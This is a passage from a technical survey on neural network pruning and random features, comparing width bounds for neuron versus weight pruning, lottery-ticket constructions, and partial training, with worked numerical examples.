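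For a fixed ε, there is also a lower bound that rises much faster with d than the bounds of Ferré and colleagues. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, a random-features model with fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) neurons can't fit better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Every neuron-subnetwork is a random-features model, so the same limit applies to pruning. On the sphere of radius R, the target behaves like R·max(Z, 0) with Z standard normal. The best polynomial of degree 3 misses this by 0.106R in root mean square, and the worst-case error can't be smaller. Other degrees give the following requirements for large d:

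| Allowed error ε | Degree that is too low | Width must be at least about |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.30R | 1 | d² |
| below 0.106R | 3 | d⁴ |
| below 0.068R | 5 | d⁶ |
| below 0.051R | 7 | d⁸ |

The exponents in the last column are slightly too high, because the theorem allows any exponent strictly below them. The d/ε and √d log(d)/ε bounds are more useful when d is moderate and ε is very small.

### Worst-case error and the equivalence theorem

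Ferré and colleagues measure worst-case error and don't allow a scale factor, whereas Malach and colleagues use average squared loss in their equivalence theorem and do allow one.

Misplaced bends affect average loss much less than worst-case error. If the nearest bend is a small distance s from where it should be, the worst-case error along the line is proportional to s, while the squared error added up along the line is proportional to s³. The lines in the two proofs also have no volume, so errors exactly on them don't affect an average over the ball.

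As a result, the required width can be smaller. On the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, the target's typical output is proportional to its slope. The upper bound of Hsu and colleagues then implies that a random layer with biases can fit the target with an average error of any fixed fraction of that typical size, using a width that is polynomial rather than exponential in d. By the equivalence theorem, pruning can do the same if the trained output weights are at most polynomially large.

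The scale factor matters most for the d/ε bound. That proof relies on each kept neuron making a bend too large to ignore. A scale factor of 0.001 would make every bend a thousand times smaller, and most would no longer break a bin. The pruned networks in the equivalence theorem work this way, keeping many neurons that each contribute very little.

These bounds are consistent with the equivalence, which allows a polynomial increase in width, because d/ε and √d log(d)/ε are both within that limit. The bound for normal output weights does not show a difference between the two methods, since training the output layer on the same hidden neurons requires the same minimum width. The width grows in proportion to 1/ε because the hidden vectors keep their random values. Deleting single connections changes those vectors and reduces the growth to a power of log(1/ε).

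The calculation for equal output weights shows that the equivalence depends on having output weights of both signs. If all the output weights are 1, pruning needs at least on the order of (R√d/(1.65ε))^(d−1) neurons to approximate a single ReLU neuron. A trained output layer, whose weights can have either sign, needs at most exp(O(√d log d)) neurons for a fixed ε, and no polynomial increase in that width would be enough for pruning.

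## What can neither method represent efficiently?

There are functions that neither method can represent at any practical width, even with the best choice of output weights or surviving neurons. The simplest known example is a single ReLU neuron with large hidden weights. Yehudai and Shamir proved this limit for random features, and it also applies to pruning because every neuron-subnetwork is itself a random-features model.

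### A linear target needs about d features

Suppose the target is ⟨w*, x⟩, where w* has length 1 and the input x is a d-dimensional standard normal vector. Suppose each feature is also linear, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩, with wᵢ pointing in a random direction. Yehudai and Shamir show that, except with probability exponentially small in d, d/2 such features leave a squared error of at least 1/4 for every choice of output weights.

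A weighted sum of such features is ⟨v, x⟩ for some v in the span of the hidden vectors, and its squared error is the squared distance from v to w*. The span of d/2 random vectors contains, on average, half of the squared length of w*, so even the best v leaves the other half as error. With d = 1,000, this minimum error has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.022, so it practically never falls below 0.25.

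Random features need d neurons to represent exactly a function that one trained linear neuron could compute. They need only d because there are only d independent linear functions, but the number of nearly independent nonlinear functions can be exponential in d.

### The theorems for one ReLU neuron

The target is now max(⟨w*, x⟩ + b*, 0), again with standard normal inputs. Theorem 4.1 of Yehudai and Shamir covers features of the form fᵢ(Wx), where W is a random matrix whose rows are drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere. Each fᵢ can be any function whose root-mean-square size is at most e^(βd). These features include those of an ordinary random layer and of the last hidden layer of a deeper random network.

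The theorem holds for some positive constants α and β and all large enough d. There is a bias b* with |b*| ≤ 6d⁴ + 1 such that, for every w* of length d³, the following is true with probability above 1 − e^(−αd). If

E[(Σᵢ uᵢfᵢ(Wx) − max(⟨w*, x⟩ + b*, 0))²] ≤ 1/50,

then

n · maxᵢ|uᵢ| ≥ e^(αd)/(200d⁴).

Either the number of features n or the largest output weight must be exponential in d. (The paper's introduction gives the length of w* as d², but the theorems have d³.)

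Theorem 4.2 allows features from any distribution, including kernel functions centered on training examples. It guarantees only that some w* of length d³ is hard. The bound on n · maxᵢ|uᵢ| is the same and holds with probability at least 1 − n·e^(−αd).

Yehudai and Shamir don't give a value for α, so their theorems can't be used to calculate the bound for a particular d. If α were 0.1, for example, the bound would exceed 1 only when d is about 280 or more.

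### A zigzag that no fixed feature resembles

The proof relies on a function that oscillates quickly. Let a = 6d² + 1 and

ψ(z) = max(z + a, 0) + 2 Σⱼ (−1)ʲ max(z + a − 2j, 0) − 1, with j running from 1 to a.

Each new ReLU term reverses the slope, so between −a and a the graph of ψ zigzags between −1 and 1 with a period of 4. If w has length d, then ⟨w, x⟩ has a standard deviation of d, so ψ(⟨w, x⟩) passes through many periods. The value of ⟨w, x⟩ almost never leaves the interval from −a to a.

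Zigzags in different directions are nearly uncorrelated. The main sine wave in ψ(⟨w, x⟩) has a frequency vector of length πd/2. Two such waves at an angle of 60 degrees have a correlation of about e^(−π²d²/8), which is below 10⁻⁵³ when d is 10. Because the zigzags are so nearly orthogonal, a fixed feature can correlate strongly with only a few of them. Averaged over all directions of w, the feature's squared correlation with the zigzag is exponentially small in d.

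The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. A weighted sum of n features, with output weights of at most C, has a correlation with a typical zigzag of at most nC times an exponentially small number. Unless nC is exponential, the sum fits the zigzag hardly better than zero does.
2. The zigzag is itself a weighted sum of about 6d² ReLU neurons and a constant. If the features could approximate all these neurons accurately, they could also approximate the zigzag. So at least one of the neurons must be hard.
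3. The errors in 6d² approximations can add up, so each neuron needs an error of order 1/d². Multiplying the neuron by d² makes this a constant error. It also raises the length of the hidden weights from d to d³ and the largest bias from about 6d² to about 6d⁴.
4. If the rows of W have no preferred direction, rotating w* makes no difference, so the result holds for every w* of the same length.

The errors in step 3 can add up to more than the printed proof allows for, and a squared error of 1/50 requires hidden weights of length about 5d³. The hard neuron in step 2 may also depend on the random draw, but Theorem 4.1 states that a single bias is hard in nearly every draw. The theorem is still true, because a different calculation, given below, shows that a neuron of length d³ with no bias is hard.

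### From random features to pruned networks

Malach and colleagues apply this limit to pruning using only the easier direction of their equivalence, that any neuron-subnetwork is also a network that training the last layer could produce. The subnetwork's output weights lie between −1 and 1, so by Theorem 4.1 the starting width k must be at least e^(αd)/(200d⁴), which is exponential in d.

The scale factor c leaves a gap in this argument. The output weights of the scaled network can be as large as c, so the theorem requires only the product kc to be exponential. It doesn't exclude a network of polynomial width with an exponentially large c, and the pruning theorem sets no upper limit on c. In such a network, the outputs of the surviving neurons might nearly cancel and leave a tiny remainder with the right shape, which c would magnify.

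Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that their bound holds without any condition on the output weights, and Kamath, Montasser and Srebro proved this in *Approximate is Good Enough*. They consider all ReLU neurons with hidden weights of length at most order d³ and bias at most order d⁴, again with standard normal inputs. If a random set of features can fit every neuron in this class with an expected loss of at most ε, for some ε below 1/4, the number of features must be exponential in d. Their loss is half the squared error, so the result covers any squared error below 1/2.

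The proof counts dimensions rather than bounding a sum of correlations, so the result doesn't depend on the size of the output weights. Take t functions with a mean square of 1 and pairwise correlations of at most 1/(2t). Because n features span at most n dimensions, they can't approximate most of these functions well when n is much smaller than t. The exact bound is n ≥ (1 − 4ε)t. Exponentially many zigzags are nearly orthogonal, so t is exponential in d.

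The limits in the proof are 14d³ and 98d⁴. They should be about 1.7 times larger to cover every ε below 1/4, because the zigzags have a mean square of 1/3 instead of 1. This correction doesn't change the orders of growth.

The result closes the gap for pruning, since multiplying the whole output by c only changes the output weights. It is weaker than Theorem 4.1 in one respect, because it shows that some neuron in the class is hard on average over the draws of the features but doesn't identify which one.

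### How steep does the neuron have to be?

A length of d³ and a bias of order d⁴ are extreme. At d = 100, the hidden weights would have length one million, and the theorem would require the neuron's output to be accurate to within 0.14. We can get a sharper result by applying the dimension count directly to a neuron without a bias. Let the target be s·max(⟨v, x⟩, 0), where v has length 1 and s is the length of the hidden weights.

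1. Split the target into spherical harmonics, sorted by degree.
2. As v rotates, the part of degree ℓ moves evenly through all the harmonics of that degree. If there are M of them, n features can capture at most a fraction n/M of this part on average.
3. If the random hidden vectors have no preferred direction, the same limit holds for each v, averaged over the draws.

For d = 100, a neuron with no bias and hidden weights of length s has parts of degree 20 and above with a combined mean square of 0.00042s², which is 0.042 when s = 10. There are 2.4 × 10²² harmonics of degree 20, and more of every higher degree, so even 10²² features would leave more than half of that 0.042, which is above 1/50. Neither method can therefore represent the neuron efficiently when s = 10.

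In general, the parts of degree d and above have a mean square of order s²/d^(3/2), and the number of harmonics of degree d is exponential in d. Exponentially many features are therefore needed once s is of order d^(3/4). This result holds for any output weights, so it applies to pruned networks with any scale factor. It also confirms Ferré and colleagues' conjecture that pruned networks without biases need exponential width, if the allowed error shrinks at least as fast as d^(−3/4).

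For a fixed s, the number of features needed is polynomial in d, but the exponent rises quickly with s. The minimum for a squared error of 1/50 is on the order of d² features when s = 1 and d³⁶ when s = 10.

### Accuracy and the size of the inputs

The pruning theorem assumes inputs of length at most 1, while standard normal inputs have length close to √d. Without biases, this difference changes only the scale, so the same calculation applies on the unit sphere, with all squared errors divided by d.

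The pruning theorem also requires answers between −1 and 1, which limits a bias-free neuron on the unit sphere to hidden weights of length 1. Such a neuron has a mean square of 1/(2d), or 0.005 for d = 100, so the zero function already has a loss of only 0.005. The number of features depends on how much of this loss has to go:

| Allowed share of the neuron's mean square | Features needed when d = 100 |
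|---|---|
| 1% | at least 3.9 million |
| 0.04% | more than 10²² |

The exponential lower bound applies when the loss has to shrink like d^(−5/2) or faster. It therefore rules out any width polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but it doesn't rule out a rough fit at a width polynomial in d.

### A neuron that is easy to learn

Yehudai and Shamir chose a single neuron as the target because gradient descent can learn one. A network with one hidden neuron can represent the target exactly if training adjusts its hidden weights. Yehudai and Shamir note that existing proofs for gradient descent usually ignore the bias, whereas their hard neuron has one. The calculation without a bias removes this mismatch.

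Learning the neuron doesn't require gradient descent. For a neuron without a bias and standard normal inputs, the expected value of y·x is w*/2, so doubling the average of y·x over the training examples gives an estimate of w*. With d = 100 and s = 10, about 500,000 examples reduce the squared error to 1/50. A random layer would need more than 10²² neurons for the same accuracy.

Random features are limited because they don't depend on the target, so the random layer has to cover every direction in which w* might point. The limit doesn't come from a shortage of data or a complicated target. Pruning has the same problem, because it selects among existing neurons without moving them.

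### Classification may be easier

These lower bounds are for squared error and don't carry over to classification, where a random-features model only has to get the sign right. Suppose the class is +1 where a ReLU neuron's output exceeds some positive threshold and −1 elsewhere. The boundary is then a hyperplane, so a linear function separates the classes perfectly. Random features can approximate that function with a modest number of features, however steep the neuron is.

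Exponential lower bounds for classification are much harder to prove. A parity is the product of a chosen subset of d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1. All 2ᵈ parities are orthogonal under the uniform distribution, and *Approximate is Good Enough* shows that fitting every one with a loss of ε (half the squared error) requires at least (1 − 2ε)2ᵈ features. With 30 inputs and a squared error of 1/2, that is more than 500 million features.

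No comparable bound for classification errors was known in 2020. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro explain this by a connection to two-layer threshold circuits, which are networks of units that output one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum exceeds a threshold. A bound for classification errors that grows faster than every polynomial, for an explicitly described class of functions and arbitrary features, would also give such a bound on the size of these circuits. The best lower bound on their size at the time grew only like d^1.5 for a function of d bits.

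A smaller bound has been proved for classification. If the label is one of the d inputs and the same features must work for every choice of input, the number of features must grow in proportion to d, for any fixed error rate below one half. A learner that searches for the right input directly needs a number of examples that grows only with log d.

### When the cost is polynomial

The same dimension-counting method shows which smooth functions can be represented efficiently. For their lower bound on the cube, Hsu and colleagues use sine and cosine waves whose frequencies are vectors of d whole numbers. As before, R is the target's steepest slope divided by the allowed error. The waves whose frequency vectors have length at most R/18 are orthogonal to one another, and they stay within the slope limit when scaled to four times the allowed error. At least one of them requires a width of at least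 a quarter of the number of such waves, whatever the output weights.

The number of waves is the number of points with whole-number coordinates in a d-dimensional ball of radius R/18. The upper bound contains the square of the same count for radius 2R, multiplied by R⁶d² and a constant. For a fixed R, the width is polynomial in d because such a point in the ball can have only a limited number of nonzero coordinates. For a fixed d, the count grows like Rᵈ. If R grows at least in proportion to √d, the count is exponential in d.

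A ReLU neuron, which is flat on one side of a single bend and linear on the other, is somewhat easier to approximate than the worst function with the same slope. For a fixed error, the number of random neurons needed becomes exponential at a slope of order d^(3/4), compared with √d for the worst function.

Hsu and colleagues also give an explicit hard function, sin(π(x₁ + … + x_ℓ)). If the distribution of the hidden vectors is symmetric across coordinates, a random layer needs at least (d choose ℓ)/4 neurons to have an even chance of approximating this function with an error of at most a quarter of its typical size. With d = 100 and ℓ = 10, this is 4.3 trillion neurons. A zigzag made of about 20 ReLU neurons, all pointing in the direction of x₁ + … + x₁₀, would be accurate enough, but a random layer contains almost no neurons that point in that direction.

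For inputs on a sphere, the result of Ghorbani and colleagues implies that for large d, the number of neurons needed stays polynomial in d only if a polynomial of some fixed degree approximates the target accurately enough. The steep neuron does not meet this condition because approximating its bend requires a higher-degree polynomial as the neuron gets steeper.

### What distribution-free gradient descent implies

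A recent theorem seems to imply the opposite, that random features can match gradient descent on networks of any kind. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, consider a class of functions that label each input +1 or −1. They assume distribution-free learning, meaning that gradient descent on some differentiable model learns every function in the class accurately, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

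By the theorem, for any probability distribution over the functions in the class, there is a distribution of random features such that, with probability 99% over the choice of function, a linear combination of the features classifies nearly all inputs correctly. The number of features is at most polynomial in Tp/g, where T is the number of training steps, p is the number of parameters, and g is the precision to which training rounds the gradients. The training batches must be large enough for the gradient estimates to be reliable at that precision.

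The proof first replaces gradient descent with a procedure that uses only approximate averages over the data. If such a procedure needs only a few of these averages to succeed, the class of functions it learns can't contain many that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. Karchmer and Malach use this to show that a single random feature has a reasonable chance of predicting a typical function in the class slightly better than guessing. Boosting then combines many of these weak features into an accurate classifier.

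This doesn't contradict the lower bounds for a ReLU neuron. Gradient descent is known to learn the neuron when the inputs are normally distributed, but the theorem requires success on every input distribution. The theorem's conclusion is also about classification, while the lower bounds are about squared error for a real-valued target. If we threshold the neuron's output to make it a classifier, the d input coordinates and a constant are the only features we need.

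The theorem also uses features chosen to suit the class of functions and the probabilities assigned to those functions. It doesn't show that a layer of ordinary random ReLU neurons would work, so it gives no width at which pruning such a layer would succeed.

Karchmer and Malach interpret the result as a limit on gradient descent. If most functions in a class have no compact representation by random features, there are some input distributions on which gradient descent can't learn the class. It may still succeed on others. For example, suppose the target is the parity of five inputs, and each input is +1 with probability 3/4. The product of the parity and one of these five inputs averages 0.063, compared with 0.016 for any other input. A learner can use this difference to find the relevant inputs one at a time. Under the uniform distribution, both averages are zero, so they don't show which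 inputs are relevant.

Karchmer and Malach use parities as their main example and say they are well known to be hard for random features. However, the exponential bound that covers arbitrary features and unlimited output weights is for squared error, while their theorem is about classification. Applying the theorem to parities in full generality would require the kind of classification bound that Kamath, Montasser and Srebro found difficult to prove.

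## Does deleting single weights or training some hidden neurons remove the limit?

Deleting single weights or training some hidden neurons lets the network represent the steep ReLU neuron on which random features fail, because both can change the features its neurons compute. Deleting single weights does this without any training, and the starting width then grows only with log(1/ε). However, the known constructions also add layers to the random network, and those layers account for much of the gain.

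### Deleting connections changes the features

Deleting a single connection sets one entry of a neuron's hidden vector to zero, so the neuron computes a different feature. A neuron with 100 inputs can compute any of 2¹⁰⁰ features, depending on which connections are deleted.

The simplest of these are the most useful. A neuron that keeps only its connection to xᵢ computes a positive multiple of max(xᵢ, 0) or max(−xᵢ, 0), depending on the sign of the connection's weight. Leaving many neurons with only this connection produces many copies of the same two features, differing only in scale.

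Deleting single weights doesn't remove the limit if the network has only one hidden layer. Suppose the input x has two coordinates and the target is σ(⟨w*, x⟩), where w* has length 1 and points between the axes. To keep the error below ε for all x of length up to 1, the network needs a neuron that bends along a line within about 4ε radians of the line where the target bends. A neuron that has lost a connection can bend only along an axis, so the network needs a neuron with both connections. A random neuron with both connections bends close enough to the target's line with probability of about 2.5ε. For ε = 0.001, the network needs about 270 random neurons to have a 50% chance of containing a suitable one, and this number grows in proportion to 1/ε.

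A second hidden layer adds up the one-input features before applying its ReLU. Pruning can then set the weighted sum inside that ReLU one input at a time, and this sum determines where the neuron bends.

### Rebuilding each weight from two neurons

Malach and colleagues use the identity a = σ(a) − σ(−a), which holds for the ReLU because one of the two terms is always zero. For one term of the target's weighted sum, it gives

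w*ᵢxᵢ = σ(w*ᵢxᵢ) − σ(−w*ᵢxᵢ).

Two hidden neurons that read only xᵢ can approximate the right-hand side. One needs a hidden weight near w*ᵢ and an output weight near 1, and the other needs a hidden weight near −w*ᵢ and an output weight near −1. Suppose the target weight is 0.6 and the random layer contains one neuron with hidden weight 0.61 and output weight 0.97, and another with hidden weight −0.62 and output weight −0.98. Their weighted outputs add up to 0.592xᵢ when xᵢ is positive and 0.608xᵢ when it is negative. Repeating this for every input and passing the results to one neuron in the next layer closely approximates σ(⟨w*, x⟩).

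Malach and colleagues prove two theorems with this construction, both for random weights drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and inputs of length at most 1:

- Theorem 2.1 covers targets with l layers of width n. With probability at least 1 − δ, a random network with 2l layers and a width polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ) contains a weight-subnetwork that ε-approximates the target. The number of surviving connections is at most a constant times dn + n²l, which is about the number of weights in the target.
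- Theorem 2.3 covers targets with one hidden layer. A random network with three layers is then enough, instead of the four that Theorem 2.1 would require, and at most a constant times dn connections survive.

Theorem 2.1 assumes that no layer of the target can make a vector longer. An error from an early layer then can't grow on its way to the output, so it is enough for each layer to add an error of at most ε/l.

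The polynomial is large, partly because the proof requires both weights of each neuron to be close to their ideal values, even though only their product matters. For a target weight of 0.6, an error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, the printed lemma requires 848,000 neurons, but about 2,100 are enough if the two weights only need the right signs and the right product.

### Adding up several random weights

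Using 2,100 neurons per weight is still wasteful, since pruning removes all but two of them. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* that pruning can keep several neurons for each target weight and add their contributions. Each neuron contributes the product of its hidden weight and its output weight. By Lueker's theorem on subset sums, a constant times log(1/ε) such products almost certainly contain a subset whose sum is within ε of the target weight. The products aren't uniformly distributed, but the theorem also holds for any distribution that includes a uniform part.

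Sharing neurons saves more. All the neurons in the next layer can use the same group of neurons that read xᵢ, because each has its own connections to the group and can keep a different subset of them. For a target with l layers of width d, each added layer of the random network then needs a width of only

C·d·log(d²l/min(ε, δ)),

where C is a constant that Pensia and colleagues don't specify. With probability 1 − δ, a single random network of this size contains approximations of all such targets at once.

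Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata reached a logarithm by a different route in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, also in 2020. They build each weight roughly as one writes a number in binary, from pieces of size 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For example, 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 is already within 0.007 of 0.6. Uniform random weights rarely supply the smallest pieces accurately enough, so Orseau and colleagues draw the weights from a distribution with density proportional to 1/|w|, which makes every halving of scale equally likely. (The proof shrinks the pieces by a factor of 3/2 rather than 2, to allow for random weights that don't match them exactly.)

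To compare the three constructions, take a target with two layers, 100 inputs and width 100, and let ε = δ = 0.01.

| Construction | Neurons in one added layer |
|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Orseau and colleagues | 5.6 million |
| Pensia and colleagues | 1,450 times C |

The logarithm matters even more in deep networks whose layers can lengthen vectors. Orseau and colleagues calculate that when weights can be as large as 1, the error allowed in each weight can shrink exponentially with depth. For ten layers of width 100 and ε = 0.01, the allowed error is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷. Finding one pair of neurons that accurate would take more than 10⁵² draws, while a binary expansion needs only 88 digits.

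The logarithmic factor can't be reduced much. For two-layer random networks, Pensia and colleagues prove that some targets of width d require a starting width of order d log(1/ε). Counting subnetworks gives the same order. A layer of k neurons with d inputs and d outputs has 2kd connections, and so at most 2^(2kd) weight-subnetworks. The d² weights of a target layer, each specified to within ε, allow about (1/ε)^(d²) different targets. Each target needs its own subnetwork, so k has to be at least about (d/2) log₂(1/ε).

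### How large is the gap, and how much of it comes from the extra layer?

*Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* compares deleting neurons with deleting connections on a single ReLU neuron without a bias. Deleting neurons requires a starting width of at least order d/ε if the output weights stay away from zero, whereas a width of order d log(d/ε) is enough for deleting connections. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and all constants dropped, the widths are 10,000 and about 920. Reducing ε to 0.0001 raises the first to a million and the second only to about 1,400.

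These figures understate the gap in high dimensions, where d/ε can be far below the width that neuron pruning needs. With d = 100, approximating the bias-free neuron with hidden weights of length 10 to a squared error of 1/50 takes more than 10²² random features. With connections deleted, d log(d/ε) is only about 1,100 for the same neuron and accuracy. That figure leaves out the constant factor and assumes a scale factor on the output.

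But the comparison isn't between networks of the same depth. The lower bounds for neuron pruning assume one hidden layer, and the construction that deletes connections uses two. Suppose we allow neuron pruning a second hidden layer as well:

1. Keep one neuron in the second hidden layer, with a positive output weight, and delete the rest.
2. Its input is a weighted sum of first-layer features with random weights. Deleting first-layer neurons changes this sum, just as it changes the output of a network with one hidden layer.
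3. Choose the deletions so that the sum approximates a positive multiple of ⟨w*, x⟩. This is a linear function, so a polynomial width is enough.
4. The second-layer neuron applies its ReLU to the sum, which gives the target up to a scale factor.

For the neuron in the example, the rule that keeps small weights of the right sign needs about 10 million first-layer neurons, far more than 1,100 but far fewer than 10²². So for a single ReLU neuron, the extra layer is enough to remove the exponential dependence on d, whichever kind of pruning we use. The dependence on ε is 1/ε² under this rule, and deleting connections reduces it to a logarithm.

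### Weights with limited precision

Computers store weights with a limited number of digits, while the subset-sum results above assume exact real numbers. In July 2026, Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale covered both cases in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*. The weights of the random network and of the target are both multiples of a step δ between −1 and 1 (here δ is not a probability), and each rebuilt weight may be off by up to Δ steps. The width needed, relative to that of the target, is then proportional to

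log((1/δ + 1)/(Δ + 1)).

If ε = Δδ is the error allowed in one weight, this equals log((1 + δ)/(ε + δ)). As the step shrinks to zero, it approaches log(1/ε), the factor of Pensia and colleagues. With Δ = 0, it is log(1/δ + 1), which is the price of reproducing every weight exactly. For a step of 1/128, the factor is 4.9 for exact weights and 3.5 if errors of three steps are acceptable. (The formal theorem for whole networks assumes that Δ is at least 1, but the subset-sum bound behind it also covers Δ = 0.)

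The logarithm in the proof comes from growth by a constant factor. Suppose subsets of the first t random numbers can reach some of the possible targets. A new number X adds every target that lies X above one already within reach. While less than half of the targets are within reach, each new number increases the number of reachable targets by at least an eighth on average, so reaching half takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the starting gap. After that, the number of targets still out of reach shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

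Kumar and colleagues also improve the guarantee, so that the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of extra neurons rather than as an inverse polynomial, as in the earlier result for exact quantized weights. In their experiments, exact solutions appeared once there were about 1.5 log M random integers between −M and M. Solving the subset-sum problems for a network with 25 million 8-bit weights took about 33 minutes on an ordinary processor. They could do this because they already had the target weights, which someone pruning a network to fit data would not have.

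### Deleting whole filters in convolutional networks

Deleting scattered weights saves little time on ordinary hardware, so similar guarantees for deleting larger groups of weights would be useful. Da Cunha and colleagues proved such a result for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across them. Each filter produces one output channel, a new image that later layers can use.

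Their random network has twice as many layers as the target, and every second layer consists of filters that look at one pixel at a time. Pruning takes two steps:

1. Delete blocks of connections so that each one-pixel filter reads a single input channel. All the filters that read the same channel then compute the same two features, up to scale.
2. Delete whole filters. Each surviving filter passes its feature to the next layer through a full set of random weights, which pruning has to accept or reject together.

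The second step is a subset-sum problem with vectors. For 3 × 3 filters and 64 output channels, each vector has 9 × 64 = 576 entries, and the chosen vectors have to add up to the target's weights in every entry. The one-pixel filter's weight multiplies all the entries of a vector, which makes them dependent, so da Cunha and colleagues needed a subset-sum theorem for dependent entries.

The number of one-pixel filters per input channel has to be of order

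p⁵c⁵ log²(pcc′l/ε),

where p is the number of pixels in a filter, c and c′ are the numbers of output and input channels, and l is the number of layers in the target. The 2023 conference version had p⁷c⁶ and a cubed logarithm. In the example, p⁵c⁵ is still 6 × 10¹³. Da Cunha and colleagues conjecture that the vector subset-sum problem really needs a number of vectors that is close to linear in their length, which would reduce these exponents considerably.

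This result is consistent with the limits on deleting neurons in one hidden layer. The two settings are easy to compare when the image is a single pixel, because each channel is then a number and each filter is an ordinary neuron. Block deletion changes the hidden vectors, which neuron pruning can't do, and it creates the copies that a random layer lacks. Whole-neuron deletion then only has to select among these copies. The random network also has the extra layers.

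### Training part of the hidden layer

Training some of the hidden neurons also changes the features. Training one is enough for the steep ReLU neuron, but a sum of ten such neurons pointing in unrelated directions would require training ten.

In *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (October 2026), He, Lao and colleagues studied two-layer networks in which only some of the hidden neurons are trained. A proportion P of the m hidden neurons have trainable weights and biases, and the others keep their random values. Training adjusts all the output weights. P = 0 gives a random-features model, and P = 1 gives a fully trained network.

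The squared error is at most a constant times

((P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀) · m/log(m/δ))^(−α),

where α depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the kernel fall. The two mismatch constants, κ₀ for the fixed neurons and κ₁ for the trainable ones, measure how well each group suits the targets. For a given accuracy, there is an ideal distribution from which to draw hidden neurons. A group's mismatch constant limits how far its actual distribution can fall short of the ideal one. If some useful kind of neuron is ten times rarer than it should be, the constant is at least 10. In the bound, a fixed neuron is worth 1/κ₀ of an ideal one.

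The proof draws the trainable neurons from the ideal distribution, so κ₁ = 1, rather than following their training. This works because the best trained hidden weights can't be worse than the drawn ones.

The headline example has inputs on a sphere in d = 5 dimensions and ReLU neurons whose random biases are ten times larger than they should be. About 83% of the fixed neurons then don't bend anywhere on the sphere, compared with 8% under the well-scaled distribution. He and colleagues use κ₀ = 67.9 and α = 7/4, and find that training 4.1% of the hidden neurons gives 90% of the improvement in the bound. With 1,000 hidden neurons, the calculation looks like this:

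| Trained hidden neurons | Equivalent number of ideal neurons | Error bound, relative to no training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 100% |
| 41 | 55 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.06% |

The 90% is a share of the absolute reduction, so the bound after training 41 neurons is still about 160 times the bound after training all of them.

The 4.1% also depends on a large value for κ₀. He and colleagues prove that, at high accuracy, the mismatch is between about 17 and 34, then double the upper figure to be safe. Using 34 and 17 in the same formula gives 8% and 16%, respectively. A larger mismatch makes random features look worse, so the first few trained neurons look better. With well-scaled biases, the formula gives 38% even with the doubled constant.

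The theorem covers only targets that are averages over random neurons with a bounded mean square of h, which are the targets that random features already handle best. It therefore doesn't apply to a single ReLU neuron.

In a network with more layers, a few trained neurons can also make fixed ones more useful. He et al. give an example where the target depends on x₂ and x₃, but nearly all the random first-layer neurons take x₁ as input. Four trained neurons compute |x₂| and |x₃| and pass each to 20 fixed neurons in the second layer, so those fixed neurons become features of x₂ and x₃. The error bound is 0.00003, compared with 0.0014 for a network with one hidden layer and the same numbers of trained and fixed neurons.

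### What the experiments measured

In their main experiments, He and colleagues measured training loss on three functions of one or two variables. They trained each network for 12,000 steps, recorded the lowest squared error on the training points, and averaged over 21 random starts. The following results are for networks with four hidden layers of 64 neurons and the GELU activation function, a smooth function similar to the ReLU.

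| Target | No hidden neurons trained | 2 per layer trained | All trained | Share of improvement from 2 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slow wave and a bump | 0.000097 | 0.0000021 | 0.00000033 | 98% |
| Five faster waves | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.00077 | 74% |
| Function of two variables | 0.17 | 0.0016 | 0.0000042 | 99% |

The losses fall steeply at first, as the bound suggests. But even when the share is close to 100%, the difference in loss can again be large. On the function of two variables, training two neurons per layer leaves a loss 375 times as large as training all of them. There was no separate test data, so the results measure how well the networks fit the training points, not how accurate they are on new inputs.

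He and colleagues also tested whether the fixed neurons contribute anything. They kept 32 trained neurons in each of five hidden layers and added up to 224 fixed ones per layer, which reduced the loss by 94%. This doesn't isolate the effect of the random features, because each trained neuron beyond the first layer also gains a trainable connection from every fixed neuron in the previous layer. The widest network had about 33,000 trainable weights and biases, and the one without fixed neurons had 4,300.

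## How are good neurons found, and how well do pruned random networks perform?

A polynomial-time procedure can find a good neuron-subnetwork, but it trains the output weights first, so it takes more computation than the training that pruning would replace. Practical searches skip that step. Most of their published accuracy figures come from deleting individual weights, which is more powerful than deleting neurons.

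### A procedure that starts by training

Malach and colleagues point out that their proof also gives an algorithm. It divides a random network into blocks of n neurons, trains each block's output weights by linear regression, and deletes every neuron whose random output weight is too far from its trained one. The proof also divides by C before this comparison, a step their remark omits. They call the algorithm "very naive" and offer it only as evidence that polynomial time is enough.

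This algorithm can't replace training, because its regressions already give the learner a trained random-features model for every block, and the pruned network only approximates the average of those models. For a model with 100 neurons, even the variance calculation showed that 5 × 10¹⁰ neurons were needed in total, so the algorithm would solve 500 million regressions, almost any one of which would be enough on its own.

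The sharper selection rule, which needs no blocks, also depends on training. Applying it to a finite dataset requires first solving N equations in N unknowns to find the function h, which amounts to training the output layer of an infinitely wide random network.

Under the sharper rule, pruning takes more storage than training the output weights. A computer can regenerate all the random weights from one seed and then needs only one bit per neuron to record whether it is kept, but 78 million neurons still need 78 million bits. The 100 trained output weights need 3,200 bits, at 32 bits each.

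### The best subset of a given layer

A more ambitious goal is to find the best neuron-subnetwork of one particular random layer. Let aᵢ(x) = uᵢσ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩) be what neuron i adds to the output. The problem is to choose each bᵢ from 0 and 1 so as to minimize the average of (Σᵢ bᵢaᵢ(x) − y)² over the training examples. This is linear regression with coefficients that can only be 0 or 1. Multiplying out the square gives

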